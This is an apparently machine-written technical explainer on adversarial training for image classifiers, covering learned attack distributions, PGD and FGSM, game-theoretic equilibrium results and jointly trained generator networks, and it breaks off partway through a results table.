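# Learned generative adversarial channels: training a neural network to produce the attack distribution for robust classification

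## What it means to treat the attacker as a probability distribution

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of several classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and small deliberate changes to the input can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial training, one of the most effective known defences, trains the classifier to label attacked inputs correctly. Usually a fixed search procedure computes each attack. A learned generative adversarial channel replaces that procedure with a second neural network, which outputs a probability distribution over attacked inputs. The classifier then trains on samples from that distribution.

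Researchers model the attacker as a probability distribution for two reasons. A single search procedure explores only part of the space of possible attacks, so a classifier trained against it may be robust to that procedure and little else. Defenders also seldom know which attack they will face, and a distribution is a natural way to represent that uncertainty. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a classifier can do well on average against a distribution of attacks and still fail against the worst of them.

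### Adversarial examples and the budget

A neural network classifier uses numerical parameters, θ, to turn an input x into a probability for each class. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on x when the correct label is y. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

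An adversarial example is an attacked input x' = x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation that makes the network err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to many inputs to add up to a large effect. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs even though none moves by more than ε, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One type of network that misclassified about 1% of clean test images misclassified 89.4% of the attacked ones, with an average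 confidence of 97.6%.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed. It stands in for the condition that a person would still see the same digit or object. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of the perturbation δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change all 784 by 0.3, for an L2 length of 8.4. With an L2 budget of 2, the attacker can turn only four pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.07. An L∞ budget of 0.3 thus allows a much larger total change than an L2 budget of 2.

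### Attacks as a search, training as a min-max problem

An attacker who knows θ can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives, pixel by pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. A one-step attack uses it once. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues,

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

so every pixel moves by the full L∞ budget in whichever direction does more harm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

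x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ].

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Each step follows the gradient in the direction that increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name. The search usually starts at a random point within the budget, and an attacker with enough time can restart it many times.

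Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging perturbation of a given input. The outer minimisation is the defender's, to find parameters that keep the loss low even there. Adversarial training works on both in turn. It runs an attack against the current θ, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs, and then attacks again. The attraction of the formula is its guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on that input, whatever method the attacker uses.

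That guarantee concerns the true maximum, however, and PGD finds only a local one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods will not easily find a much higher loss, though they could not rule out isolated maxima. The maxima they found lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. An image thus has many quite different perturbations that produce roughly the same loss, and an attacker model that contains only one of them leaves out the rest.

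Training on one-step attacks works poorly when the perturbation budget is large. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. Training on PGD worked better, but robust accuracy always depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of their PGD-trained networks classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

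Gradient masking makes such measurements unreliable. It occurs when the classifier's gradients stop leading to successful attacks even though such attacks still exist, so a gradient-based test overestimates robustness. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, suspected gradient masking in several defences that had withstood PGD but then failed against other attacks.

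### The adversarial channel and its four kinds

An adversarial channel is a conditional distribution p(x'|x, θ): it gives the probability of each attacked input x' for a given clean input x and given classifier parameters θ. The term is that of Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, and the image behind it comes from communications engineering, where a message enters a noisy line and a corrupted version comes out. The distribution depends on θ because an attacker may know the classifier. During training it may depend on the correct label y as well. With a channel in place, the defender's problem becomes

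min over θ of E[ L(θ, x', y) ], with x' drawn from p(x'|x, θ).

An average over attacks has replaced the maximum. What the classifier gains from training depends on the distribution that the designer puts in.

The narrowest distribution is a point mass, which puts all the probability on one computed attack, such as the end point of a PGD run. Every draw for the same x and θ then gives the same x'. If that point is the true worst case, the formula above reduces to the min-max problem, so ordinary adversarial training is the special case of a channel with no randomness.

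At the other extreme is plain noise, x' = x + η, where η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. This channel ignores θ, so it is a weak attack that puts little probability on the most damaging perturbations. In the linear unit described earlier, random shifts of +ε and −ε mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, they typically change the sum by about εm√n, while a deliberate attack changes it by εmn, which is 28 times more for 784 pixels. Training on noise also gives little protection. In MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

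A mixture of known attacks tries to combine spread with damage. The designer chooses component channels p₁, …, p_K and weights π₁, …, π_K that add up to 1, and sets

p(x'|x, θ) = π₁ p₁(x'|x, θ) + … + π_K p_K(x'|x, θ).

To draw a sample, a program picks a component according to the weights and runs it. One component might be a one-step attack with Gaussian noise added to its output, another an attack with a different loss, and a third the clean input itself, which helps the classifier stay accurate on unattacked data. In practice, the designer fills each training batch with examples from each component in the chosen proportions. The weakness of a mixture is that it gives little or no probability to attacks unlike the components the designer chose.

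In a learned channel, a trained network outputs the attack distribution. The designer fixes the network's form, the budget and the objective, which is to raise the classifier's loss, but doesn't list the attacks. Gradient-based training then determines how the network spreads probability across them.

### How a network outputs a distribution

The most direct way for a network to represent a distribution is to output a mean and a spread for every pixel. For an MNIST digit, it produces 784 means μ and 784 values of log σ, using the logarithm to keep each σ positive. A sample is then μ + σr, where r is standard Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel. This distribution has a simple density, which makes it easy to calculate how spread out it is. But the pixels vary independently around a single centre. If an image has several distant perturbations that do equal damage, as the PGD experiments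 of Mądry and colleagues suggest, a single Gaussian cannot concentrate on all of them.

The alternative is to feed a random noise vector z into the network along with the image, so that δ = g(x, z) for a generator g. Different values of z can then give different perturbations. The pixels of a perturbation can vary together in patterns, and in principle the samples can fall into several separate groups. However, there is no longer a formula for the density, so any measure of spread has to be approximated. The generator may also ignore z, which would make the attacker deterministic again.

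Both forms need some way to keep the perturbation within the budget. Gaussian samples are unbounded, and in many dimensions even small noise in each pixel adds up to a large perturbation. With σ = 0.1 in each of 784 pixels, the typical L2 norm is 2.8. Dong and colleagues enforce an L∞ budget by setting δ = ε · tanh(u), where u is the Gaussian sample. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε.

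The attacker can also fit a separate μ and σ to each image by gradient steps, without a network. Dong and colleagues estimate that this makes training about k times slower than PGD-based training with the same number of steps, where k is the number of random samples per step. An amortised attacker avoids the repeated search by using a single network for every input, which produces the distribution for an image in one pass. But the network has to do reasonably well on all images, so it may miss a perturbation that a dedicated search on one image would find.

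Training the attacker network raises a technical problem. Let φ be its parameters. To improve φ by gradient ascent, a program needs to know how the expected loss changes with φ, but a random draw stands between the two, and one cannot differentiate a draw in the ordinary way. A general-purpose estimator exists, which multiplies the loss of each sample by the gradient of the sample's log-probability. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, rejected it as impractical because its variance is very high. Their remedy, the reparameterisation trick, is to move the randomness out of the way. Rather than draw u from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program draws r from a standard Gaussian and computes u = μ + σr. The two procedures give the same distribution, so for any function f

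E[ f(u) ] = E[ f(μ + σr) ].

The average on the right-hand side is over r, whose distribution does not depend on φ, so we can move the derivative inside the average. For a given draw of r, the derivative is f′(u) with respect to μ and r·f′(u) with respect to σ.

Suppose μ = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and the draw is r = 1.5. Then u = 0.4. If the loss at that point rises by 3 per unit of u, the gradient is 3 for the mean and 4.5 for the spread. Because the sample is above the mean and the loss is still rising there, the update shifts the distribution upwards and widens it. Over many draws, such updates move probability towards damaging perturbations. The gradient passes from the loss back through the classifier to δ, then through μ and σ to φ. A learned attacker trained this way needs informative gradients from the classifier, as PGD does, and gradient masking can make both attacks less effective.

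Attacker and classifier then train in alternation. For each batch of data, the program:

1. draws perturbations from the attacker and adjusts φ to raise the classifier's loss, with θ held fixed;
2. draws fresh perturbations from the updated attacker and adjusts θ to lower the loss, with φ held fixed.

The pattern comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The real images in a GAN's training data pull the generator towards the distribution they came from. The loop above has no real attacks, and the attacker's only training signal is the classifier's loss. The attack distribution therefore concentrates on the current classifier's weaknesses, within the limits of the attacker network's form. Unlike in PGD training, the attacker may take only a step or so per batch, in which case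 the classifier trains against an attacker that has not fully adapted to it.

The coverage of an attack distribution is the extent to which it gives appreciable probability to the attacks a real adversary would use. Dong and colleagues expect that the adversarial examples various attack algorithms generate probably lie where the learned distribution has high probability. This is a conjecture that only experiments with other attacks can test.

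### Average loss and worst-case loss

Fix an input and a classifier, and let M be the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Let p be any distribution over perturbations within the budget. Every perturbation that p can produce has a loss of at most M, and an average of numbers that are each at most M is itself at most M. Hence

When δ is drawn from a distribution p over perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the expected loss is at most the worst-case loss, i.e. E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

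The two sides are equal only when p puts all its probability on perturbations that reach the maximum.

If the attacker's sole aim is to raise the average loss, a point mass on a single worst perturbation is optimal, and spreading probability over other perturbations cannot improve the attack. For the same reason, as Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, randomising does not strengthen an attacker who moves after the classifier under a hard limit on every perturbation. A designer who wants variety must therefore reward it in the objective, usually with an entropy term.

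The direction of the inequality determines what each kind of training guarantees the defender. Ordinary adversarial training, if it finds the maximum, reduces an upper bound on the loss under every distribution within the budget, including plain noise. Training against a learned distribution reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can still be arbitrarily high when that bound is low.

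Suppose that for every input in a test set, 10% of the learned attacker's samples fool the classifier. If the attacker draws one sample per input, the classifier is right 90% of the time. But every input has at least one perturbation within the budget that fools the classifier, so an adversary who chooses the perturbation instead of sampling it will find one each time, and accuracy falls to 0%. Both figures are correct for the same classifier under the same budget.

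The attacker in this example does not need gradients. Someone who can sample from the distribution and check the classifier's answer succeeds on 65% of inputs within 10 draws and on 99.5% within 50. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) proved that, for two-class classifiers that take a weighted vote, the error rate under one random perturbation is at most the error rate under the worst of n random perturbations, which is at most the true worst-case error rate. Reporting the worst of many samples is therefore a stricter test than reporting an average, but it still misses perturbations to which the sampler gives no probability. If the harmful region has probability zero under p, the classifier scores 100% for any number of draws, while its worst-case accuracy can remain at 0%.

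Viallard and colleagues also showed that the worst-case error exceeds the average error by at most the total variation distance between the sampled attacks and the worst-case attacks. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the example it must be at least 0.9. The bound helps little in practice when a smooth distribution is tested on a finite set of images. Such a distribution gives zero probability to any single worst point, so the distance is 1, which the gap between the two errors can never exceed anyway.

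A more useful statement compares the learned distribution p with a particular adversary's attacks. Suppose the adversary draws perturbations from a distribution q, and p gives every set of perturbations at least c times its probability under q, for some c between 0 and 1. Since the loss is never negative, the average loss under q is at most the average loss under p divided by c. If c is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of the learned attacker's samples, it errs on at most 10% of the adversary's. If it errs on 10% of the learned attacker's samples, as in the example, the bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing. A useful bound therefore requires both good coverage of q and a low average error under p. This is harder to achieve against an adversary who adapts to the finished classifier, because q then depends on the final θ, and c must hold for those parameters even though the attacker network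 trained mostly against earlier ones.

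## When a random attacker beats a fixed one: a five-point example

Randomness can help an attacker who has to commit first, because the classifier can then adapt and a predictable attack is easier to undo. It does not help an attacker who replies to a finished classifier under a hard limit. During training, attacker networks often have to commit first, because the classifier's next update responds to the perturbations they have just produced. Wang and colleagues calculated how much such an attacker gains from randomness in an example small enough to work through by hand.

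### The channel game and its value

In their game, an input X has a label Y. The attacker chooses a channel P(Z|X,Y) and uses it to replace X with an attacked input Z (written x' earlier). The classifier sees only Z and chooses q(Y|Z), the probability of each label given Z. Its loss is the cross-entropy −log q(Y|Z).

A budget ε can limit every perturbation, so that the distance between X and Z never exceeds ε, or it can limit only the average distance. Suppose ε is 1 and an input lies at distance 2 from the nearest point where the classifier errs. Under a limit on every perturbation, no attacker can reach that point. Under an average limit, a random attacker can succeed half the time by moving the input by 2 half the time and leaving it alone otherwise. A fixed attack on this one input always fails, because it must move the input by the same distance every time, and that distance can be at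 most 1. Randomness therefore strengthens an attacker who moves second only when the limit applies to the average. Even then, the advantage shrinks when there are many inputs, since a fixed attack can move half of them by 2 and leave the rest alone. The budgets in the previous section all limit every perturbation.

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues gives the value of the game, which is the loss that results when both sides play as well as they can:

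min over q of max over P(Z|X,Y) of E[ −log q(Y|Z) ]
= max over P(Z|X,Y) of min over q of E[ −log q(Y|Z) ]
= max over P(Z|X,Y) of H(Y|Z).

In the first line the classifier commits and the attacker replies. In the second the attacker commits and the classifier replies. Because the two are equal, neither side loses anything by going first. H(Y|Z) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known:

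H(Y|Z) = −Σ_z P(z) Σ_y P(y|z) log P(y|z).

It is zero when Z determines the label. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes, which it reaches only when every class is equally likely for every value of Z.

For any fixed attack, the expected loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's output q is from the true label probabilities P(Y|Z). The divergence is never negative and is zero when they match, so the classifier's best reply is to output the true probabilities, which reduces the loss to H(Y|Z). An attacker who moves first should therefore choose the channel that leaves the most uncertainty about the label.

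The theorem requires the set of channels open to the attacker to be closed and also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Both kinds of limit meet this condition, but the set of fixed attacks does not, because an even mixture of two different fixed attacks is a random one. The loss must be the cross-entropy, and the classifier q can be any conditional distribution, not only one that a particular network can represent. This form of the theorem covers finite sets of inputs and labels. Wang and colleagues extend it to continuous inputs by slightly enlarging the class of decision rules, and the maximum and minimum then become bounds that the players may approach without reaching.

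### Five points on a line

The possible inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Clean data fall on 0, 2 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, and each of these points is its own class. The attacker can move an input by at most 1, so classes 0 and 2 can overlap only at 1, and classes 2 and 4 only at 3.

The best fixed attack sends 0 to 1, 4 to 3, and 2 always to the same side, say to 1. One third of the time, a classifier that has adapted to this attack receives a 3, which can only come from class 4. The other two thirds of the time it receives a 1, which is equally likely to come from class 0 or class 2, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits.

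Now let the attacker send 2 to 1 or to 3 with equal chance. Each of the two points then turns up half the time. A 1 comes from class 0 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and from class 2 with probability 1/3. The remaining uncertainty is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits,

and by symmetry it is the same at 3. Randomness has raised the loss by 38%. Both figures agree with the general expressions that Wang and colleagues give, h₂(1/3) for the random attack, where h₂ is the entropy of a two-way choice, and (2/3) log 2 for the fixed one.

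The theorem also implies that some classifier has a loss of at most 0.918 bits against every attacker. This is the classifier matched to the random attack. At point 1 it gives class 0 a probability of 2/3 and class 2 a probability of 1/3, and at point 3 it gives class 4 a probability of 2/3 and class 2 a probability of 1/3.

| True class | Points the attacker can choose | Probability of the true class at 1 or 3 | Loss there, in bits |
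|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1.585 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 2/3 | 0.585 |

The three classes are equally common, so the average loss is (0.585 + 1.585 + 0.585)/3 = 0.918 bits. This loss is the same whether the attacker sends 2 to 1, to 3, or to either at random. So an attacker who moves second does as well with a fixed attack as with the random one, and the attacker needs to be unpredictable only when moving first.

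This guarantee depends on the classifier's output at 0, 2 and 4. The random attack, though optimal, never produces these points, so a classifier can fit the attack distribution perfectly and still output anything there. If it assigns probability 1 to the right class at each of them, its loss there is zero and the limit of 0.918 bits holds. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over the three classes, its loss on clean data is 1.585 bits, and the most damaging attack is to leave every input unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore require the classifier to keep its loss within the game's value against every allowed attack, including those the optimal attacker never uses.

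The random attack's advantage also depends on measuring harm by cross-entropy rather than error rate. A classifier that answers 0 at points 0 and 1, 2 at point 2, and 4 at points 3 and 4 is wrong only on class 2, so its error rate is at most 1/3 under any attack. The fixed attack already forces an error rate of 1/3, so the random attack makes the classifier's probabilities more uncertain but doesn't force more errors.

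Preparing for an attacker stronger than the real one also increases the loss. Wang and colleagues took a randomly chosen distribution over five inputs and five classes and computed the optimal classifier for each of a range of limits on the average squared distance. They then attacked every classifier at every limit. At each limit, the classifier computed for that limit had the lowest loss. The one computed for a limit of 1.95 ignored its input and always gave the overall class frequencies, so its loss was as high on clean data as under attack.

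*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) uses a related formulation that doesn't involve a classifier. It defines the optimal attack as the one that minimises the mutual information between the label Y and the attacked input Z. Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and the attacker cannot change H(Y), so this is the same as maximising H(Y|Z). Such an attack harms any classifier that relies on the attacked input. The paper also shows, for Gaussian signals and an average limit on the attack, that the attack becomes much less effective when the input contains many redundant copies of the label information.

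### Randomising the classifier as well

Randomness can also help when the loss is the error rate, if the classifier has to come from a limited family. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points. Half the data lie at 0 and have label −1. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal chance. The attacker can again move a point by at most 1. The two available classifiers are f₁, which answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂, which answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each errs on a quarter of the clean data, and an attacker who knows which one is in use can make it err every time.

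Suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move every +1 point to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But a point that starts at 0 has to move left or right, and each move fools only one classifier, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker always moves those points to the right, the defender can switch to f₁ and bring the error rate down to 1/2. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, the defender can't get the error rate below 3/4 with any choice between f₁ and f₂. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, called mixed because both sides randomise. The equilibrium depends on restricting the defender to these two classifiers, since one that always answered −1 would have an error rate of only 1/2.

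Meunier and colleagues prove that this balance holds beyond the example. When attacker and classifier can both randomise, the value of the game does not depend on who moves first. The theorem requires the loss to be non-negative and bounded, and to satisfy a mild continuity condition in the input. It covers error rates as well as smooth losses. It does not require convexity in the classifier's parameters, because the defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers and the expected loss is linear in that distribution. For any tolerance greater than zero, there is a pair of strategies within that tolerance of equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss meets a further continuity condition in the parameters.

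They also give algorithms for a finite set of classifiers, where the defender only has to find the best weights for the mixture. The first algorithm finds the worst attack on the current mixture, lowers the weights of the classifiers that it harms most, and repeats. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. However, finding the exact worst attack is usually NP-hard, i.e. no efficient general method is known. The second algorithm therefore replaces the maximum with a softened version computed from m random perturbations:

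α log[ (1/m) Σ_j exp(loss_j / α) ],

where loss_j is the mixture's loss on the j-th perturbation. For large α this is close to the average loss over the samples, and as α approaches zero it becomes the largest loss among them. It thus lies between the two objectives that the previous section compared.

The accuracy of the softened objective depends on coverage, the share C of random perturbations whose loss comes within β of the worst possible. The error from softening is at most 2α|log C| + β. The bound on the error from using finitely many samples contains the factor e^(M/α), where M is the largest possible loss. Suppose M is 1 and one perturbation in a million comes within β of the worst. Setting α to 0.01 limits the softening error to about 0.28 plus β, but the sampling factor is then e¹⁰⁰. The actual errors may be far smaller than these upper bounds, but the bounds give no useful assurance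 for image classifiers.

On a two-dimensional problem with ten linear classifiers, both algorithms converged, and the best mixture beat the best single classifier once the L2 budget exceeded 2. For CIFAR-10 images, Meunier and colleagues used a heuristic to train up to four networks together, attacking the current mixture with ten steps of PGD and updating the networks and the mixture weights in turn. Under a stronger variant of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the mixtures were more than 1% more robust than a single adversarially trained network and no less accurate on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The gain is small for so much extra training, and the evidence is weak because Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs and chose which version of each model to keep using the test images. They also caution against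 drawing precise conclusions.

### A generator trained against a class of classifiers

The attacker in these experiments was still PGD. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, trained a neural network for the role, with a different purpose. Their attacker wants to fool a classifier that it can neither inspect nor query. It knows only that the target belongs to some class F, for instance all networks of a certain architecture, and it has data similar to the target's training data. Its safest plan is to prepare for the classifier in F that is hardest to fool:

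max over g of min over f in F of E[ L(f(g(x, y, r)), y) ],

where g is the generator, r its random input, and L the loss of the classifier f on the attacked input. The attacker moves first here, so randomness can help. During training, a representative classifier from F learns to label the generator's output correctly while the generator learns to fool it.

Bose and colleagues call the inner minimum the F-entropy of the attack distribution, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier in F can achieve on it. When F contains every possible classifier, the F-entropy is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), and the game becomes that of Wang and colleagues. For a smaller F, the F-entropy is at least as large, because the classifiers cannot use some of the patterns that reveal the label. The best attack therefore depends on F. On a standard test set of points arranged in two interleaved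 half-moons, the best attack on linear classifiers shifted each class as a block, while the best attack on polynomial classifiers pushed the tips of the moons towards each other.

As in the earlier theorems, the order of play makes no difference if the loss, the distance and F are all convex and the generator can represent any attack within the budget. An equilibrium attack need not be random. For example, with linear classifiers under an L∞ budget, it moves each input by the full budget against the sign of every weight, if no equilibrium weight is zero.

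Bose and colleagues' network encodes the image, draws a category at random from as many categories as there are classes, and decodes the image, label and category into a perturbation. With ten classes, it can produce about ten different perturbations of each image. They also added a term that rewards the representative classifier for accuracy on clean data, and found it essential for the strongest attacks. The term steers the generator towards classifiers that resemble real targets, which are usually trained to do well on ordinary inputs.

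Their attacks transferred well to undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.03125, a generator trained with VGG-16 caused an error rate of 96.1% in ResNet-18 networks, compared with 64.5% for the best rival method. Against a public network trained on PGD attacks, the error rate rose from 12.9% on clean images to 21.6%, compared with 17.2% for the best rival. This is far below the roughly 54% that PGD reached in the previous section with full access to the parameters and nearly the same budget. Bose and colleagues left testing whether the game produces a robust classifier to future work.

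### Why two networks need not reach the equilibrium

None of these theorems guarantees that a generator and a classifier trained by alternating gradient steps will reach the equilibrium. One reason is that networks form restricted families. The average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any single network of the same size, so the class F is not convex. Families of attack distributions can be restricted in the same way. In the five-point example, the optimal attacker moves 2 to 1 or 3 and never leaves it in place. A single Gaussian cannot do this, because if it is centred on 2 it puts most of its probability where the attack is harmless, and if it is centred to one side it is predictable. Bose and colleagues point out that large networks can approximate any function and form a set that is "almost convex", which makes an approximate equilibrium plausible but does not prove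 that one exists.

Another reason is that training adjusts the network parameters θ and φ, and the loss is not convex in θ or concave in φ, even though cross-entropy is convex in the classifier's output probabilities q and the expected loss is linear in the attacker's distribution. For example, two networks with the same hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but a network with the average of their parameters generally computes a different one. Gradient steps can therefore stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that convergence of gradient methods in such games is an unsolved problem.

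Even when an equilibrium exists and both players always give their best reply, they can cycle around it forever. Suppose the attacker in the five-point example starts by sending 2 to 1. The classifier adapts by assigning probability one to class 4 when it sees a 3. The attacker's best reply is to send 2 to 3, where the loss is infinite because the classifier gives class 2 a probability of zero. The classifier then adapts by assigning probability one to class 0 when it sees a 1, so the attacker goes back to 1. Over many rounds, the attacker uses each side half the time, which is the equilibrium mixture, but in each round the attack is fixed and the classifier is adapted to the other one. Starting at the equilibrium does not help much, because the attacker does equally well against the matched classifier with any mixture of 1 and 3. The loss therefore does not keep the attack random, which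 is one reason to add an entropy term.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that ordinary adversarial training can fail to converge in this way. Their classifier is linear, and some of its input features are weak, meaning that the feature's average value is +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with μ smaller than the budget ε. Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the positive class's average from 0.01 to −0.01, and the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the average from 0.01 to 0.03 instead, and the weight turns positive again. At equilibrium the attacker uses only half the budget, just enough to bring both averages to zero, and the classifier ignores the feature. Balcan and colleagues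 show that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives no weight to any feature the attacker can cancel. Bose and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers excludes this case of zero weights.

In a simulation with 2,000 weak features and one reliable feature that was correct 70% of the time, adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues compared adversarial training with a direct method, which writes the worst attack as a formula in the classifier's weights and minimises the resulting loss, so that each update accounts for the attacker's response. The direct method reached 70% on both measures. For a linear classifier separating handwritten zeros from ones at an L∞ budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% with adversarial training and about 80% with the direct method. No such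 formula exists for deep networks, so the direct method cannot be applied to them unchanged.

The proof assumes that each player replies perfectly in every round, whereas practical training changes the classifier only a little at a time. On the same digits, the two methods were about equally robust when the classifier took one gradient step per round, but the robust accuracy of adversarial training fell by 10% with a second step and by almost 20% with a third. Small steps do not always solve the problem. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work on a family of gradual update rules, known as follow-the-regularised-leader, under which the players' average payoffs approach the equilibrium value while their strategies keep cycling. A classifier saved at the end of such a run is one point on the cycle, so its robustness may depend on when training stopped.

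## Generators trained jointly with the classifier, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups trained an attack network and a classifier together. They had no guarantee that the two would reach an equilibrium, and judged the result by experiment. Their generators differ mainly in their inputs and training objectives, which also determine whether a generator produces a distribution of attacks or a single perturbation for each image. The groups tested their classifiers with the attacks then in use, mostly FGSM and PGD with up to 100 steps, so the robust accuracies they reported are upper bounds. Later re-tests used stronger attacks.

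### A generator that receives the image

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, gave their generator G an image and trained it to output one number for each pixel and colour channel. As in the method of Dong and colleagues, a final tanh layer and a multiplication by ε keep the perturbation, δ = εG(x), within the L∞ budget. With φ for the generator's parameters and θ for the classifier's, the two networks compete over a single quantity:

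min over θ of max over φ of Σ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + εG(x), y) ],

where the sum runs over the training images. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images. The generator affects only the second, so its whole reward is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on attacked images. Wang and Yu set λ to 1 throughout. The same image always gives the same perturbation, which makes this channel a point mass.

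For colour images, the generator is an encoder-decoder. Convolutional layers shrink the 32 × 32 image to an 8 × 8 grid of features, six more blocks of layers process the grid, and a final group of layers expands it back to full size. The MNIST generator is smaller. The classifiers are a small convolutional network for MNIST and a version of ResNet-18 for colour images.

Once trained, the generator uses neither the classifier's parameters nor its gradients. Wang and Yu believed that it therefore resembled a black-box attacker, who cannot see the parameters, more closely than PGD does, since PGD is a white-box attack that uses full knowledge of the classifier. They also argued that training a network of limited size to resist the worst perturbation of every image lowers its accuracy on clean images, and that training against a weaker attacker lowers it less.

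Both networks started from random weights. When Wang and Yu updated them equally often, the classifier improved too fast. Training settled at points where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have strengthened it. They therefore trained the generator for five gradient steps on each batch before every classifier update. On MNIST they ran five such rounds, or 25 steps.

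Their other stabilising measure was a penalty on the classifier. If F(θ, φ) is the quantity in the formula above, the classifier minimises

F(θ, φ) + (γ/2) ‖∇φ F(θ, φ)‖², with γ = 0.01.

A large gradient with respect to φ means that the generator can undo the classifier's progress with one small step, and the penalty steers the classifier away from such positions. To a first approximation, the gradient of the penalised objective is

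∇θ F(θ, φ + γ∇φF),

which is the classifier's ordinary gradient against a generator that has already taken a step of size γ. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the generator's own step size was also 0.01. Momentum aside, the classifier therefore trained against the generator's next position instead of its current one. The direct method of Balcan and colleagues avoided the failures of alternating training by taking the attacker's full response into account, and this penalty does the same for a single step.

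Wang and Yu compared their classifiers with undefended and PGD-trained ones. The white-box attacks were FGSM and ten steps of PGD. For the black-box tests, they trained a second copy of each of the three classifiers with a different random seed, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the copies, and applied them to the classifier under test. The last column below gives the lowest of the six black-box accuracies. All figures are percentages.

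| Data and L∞ budget | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Lowest black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | none | 99.4 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| | PGD | 98.7 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
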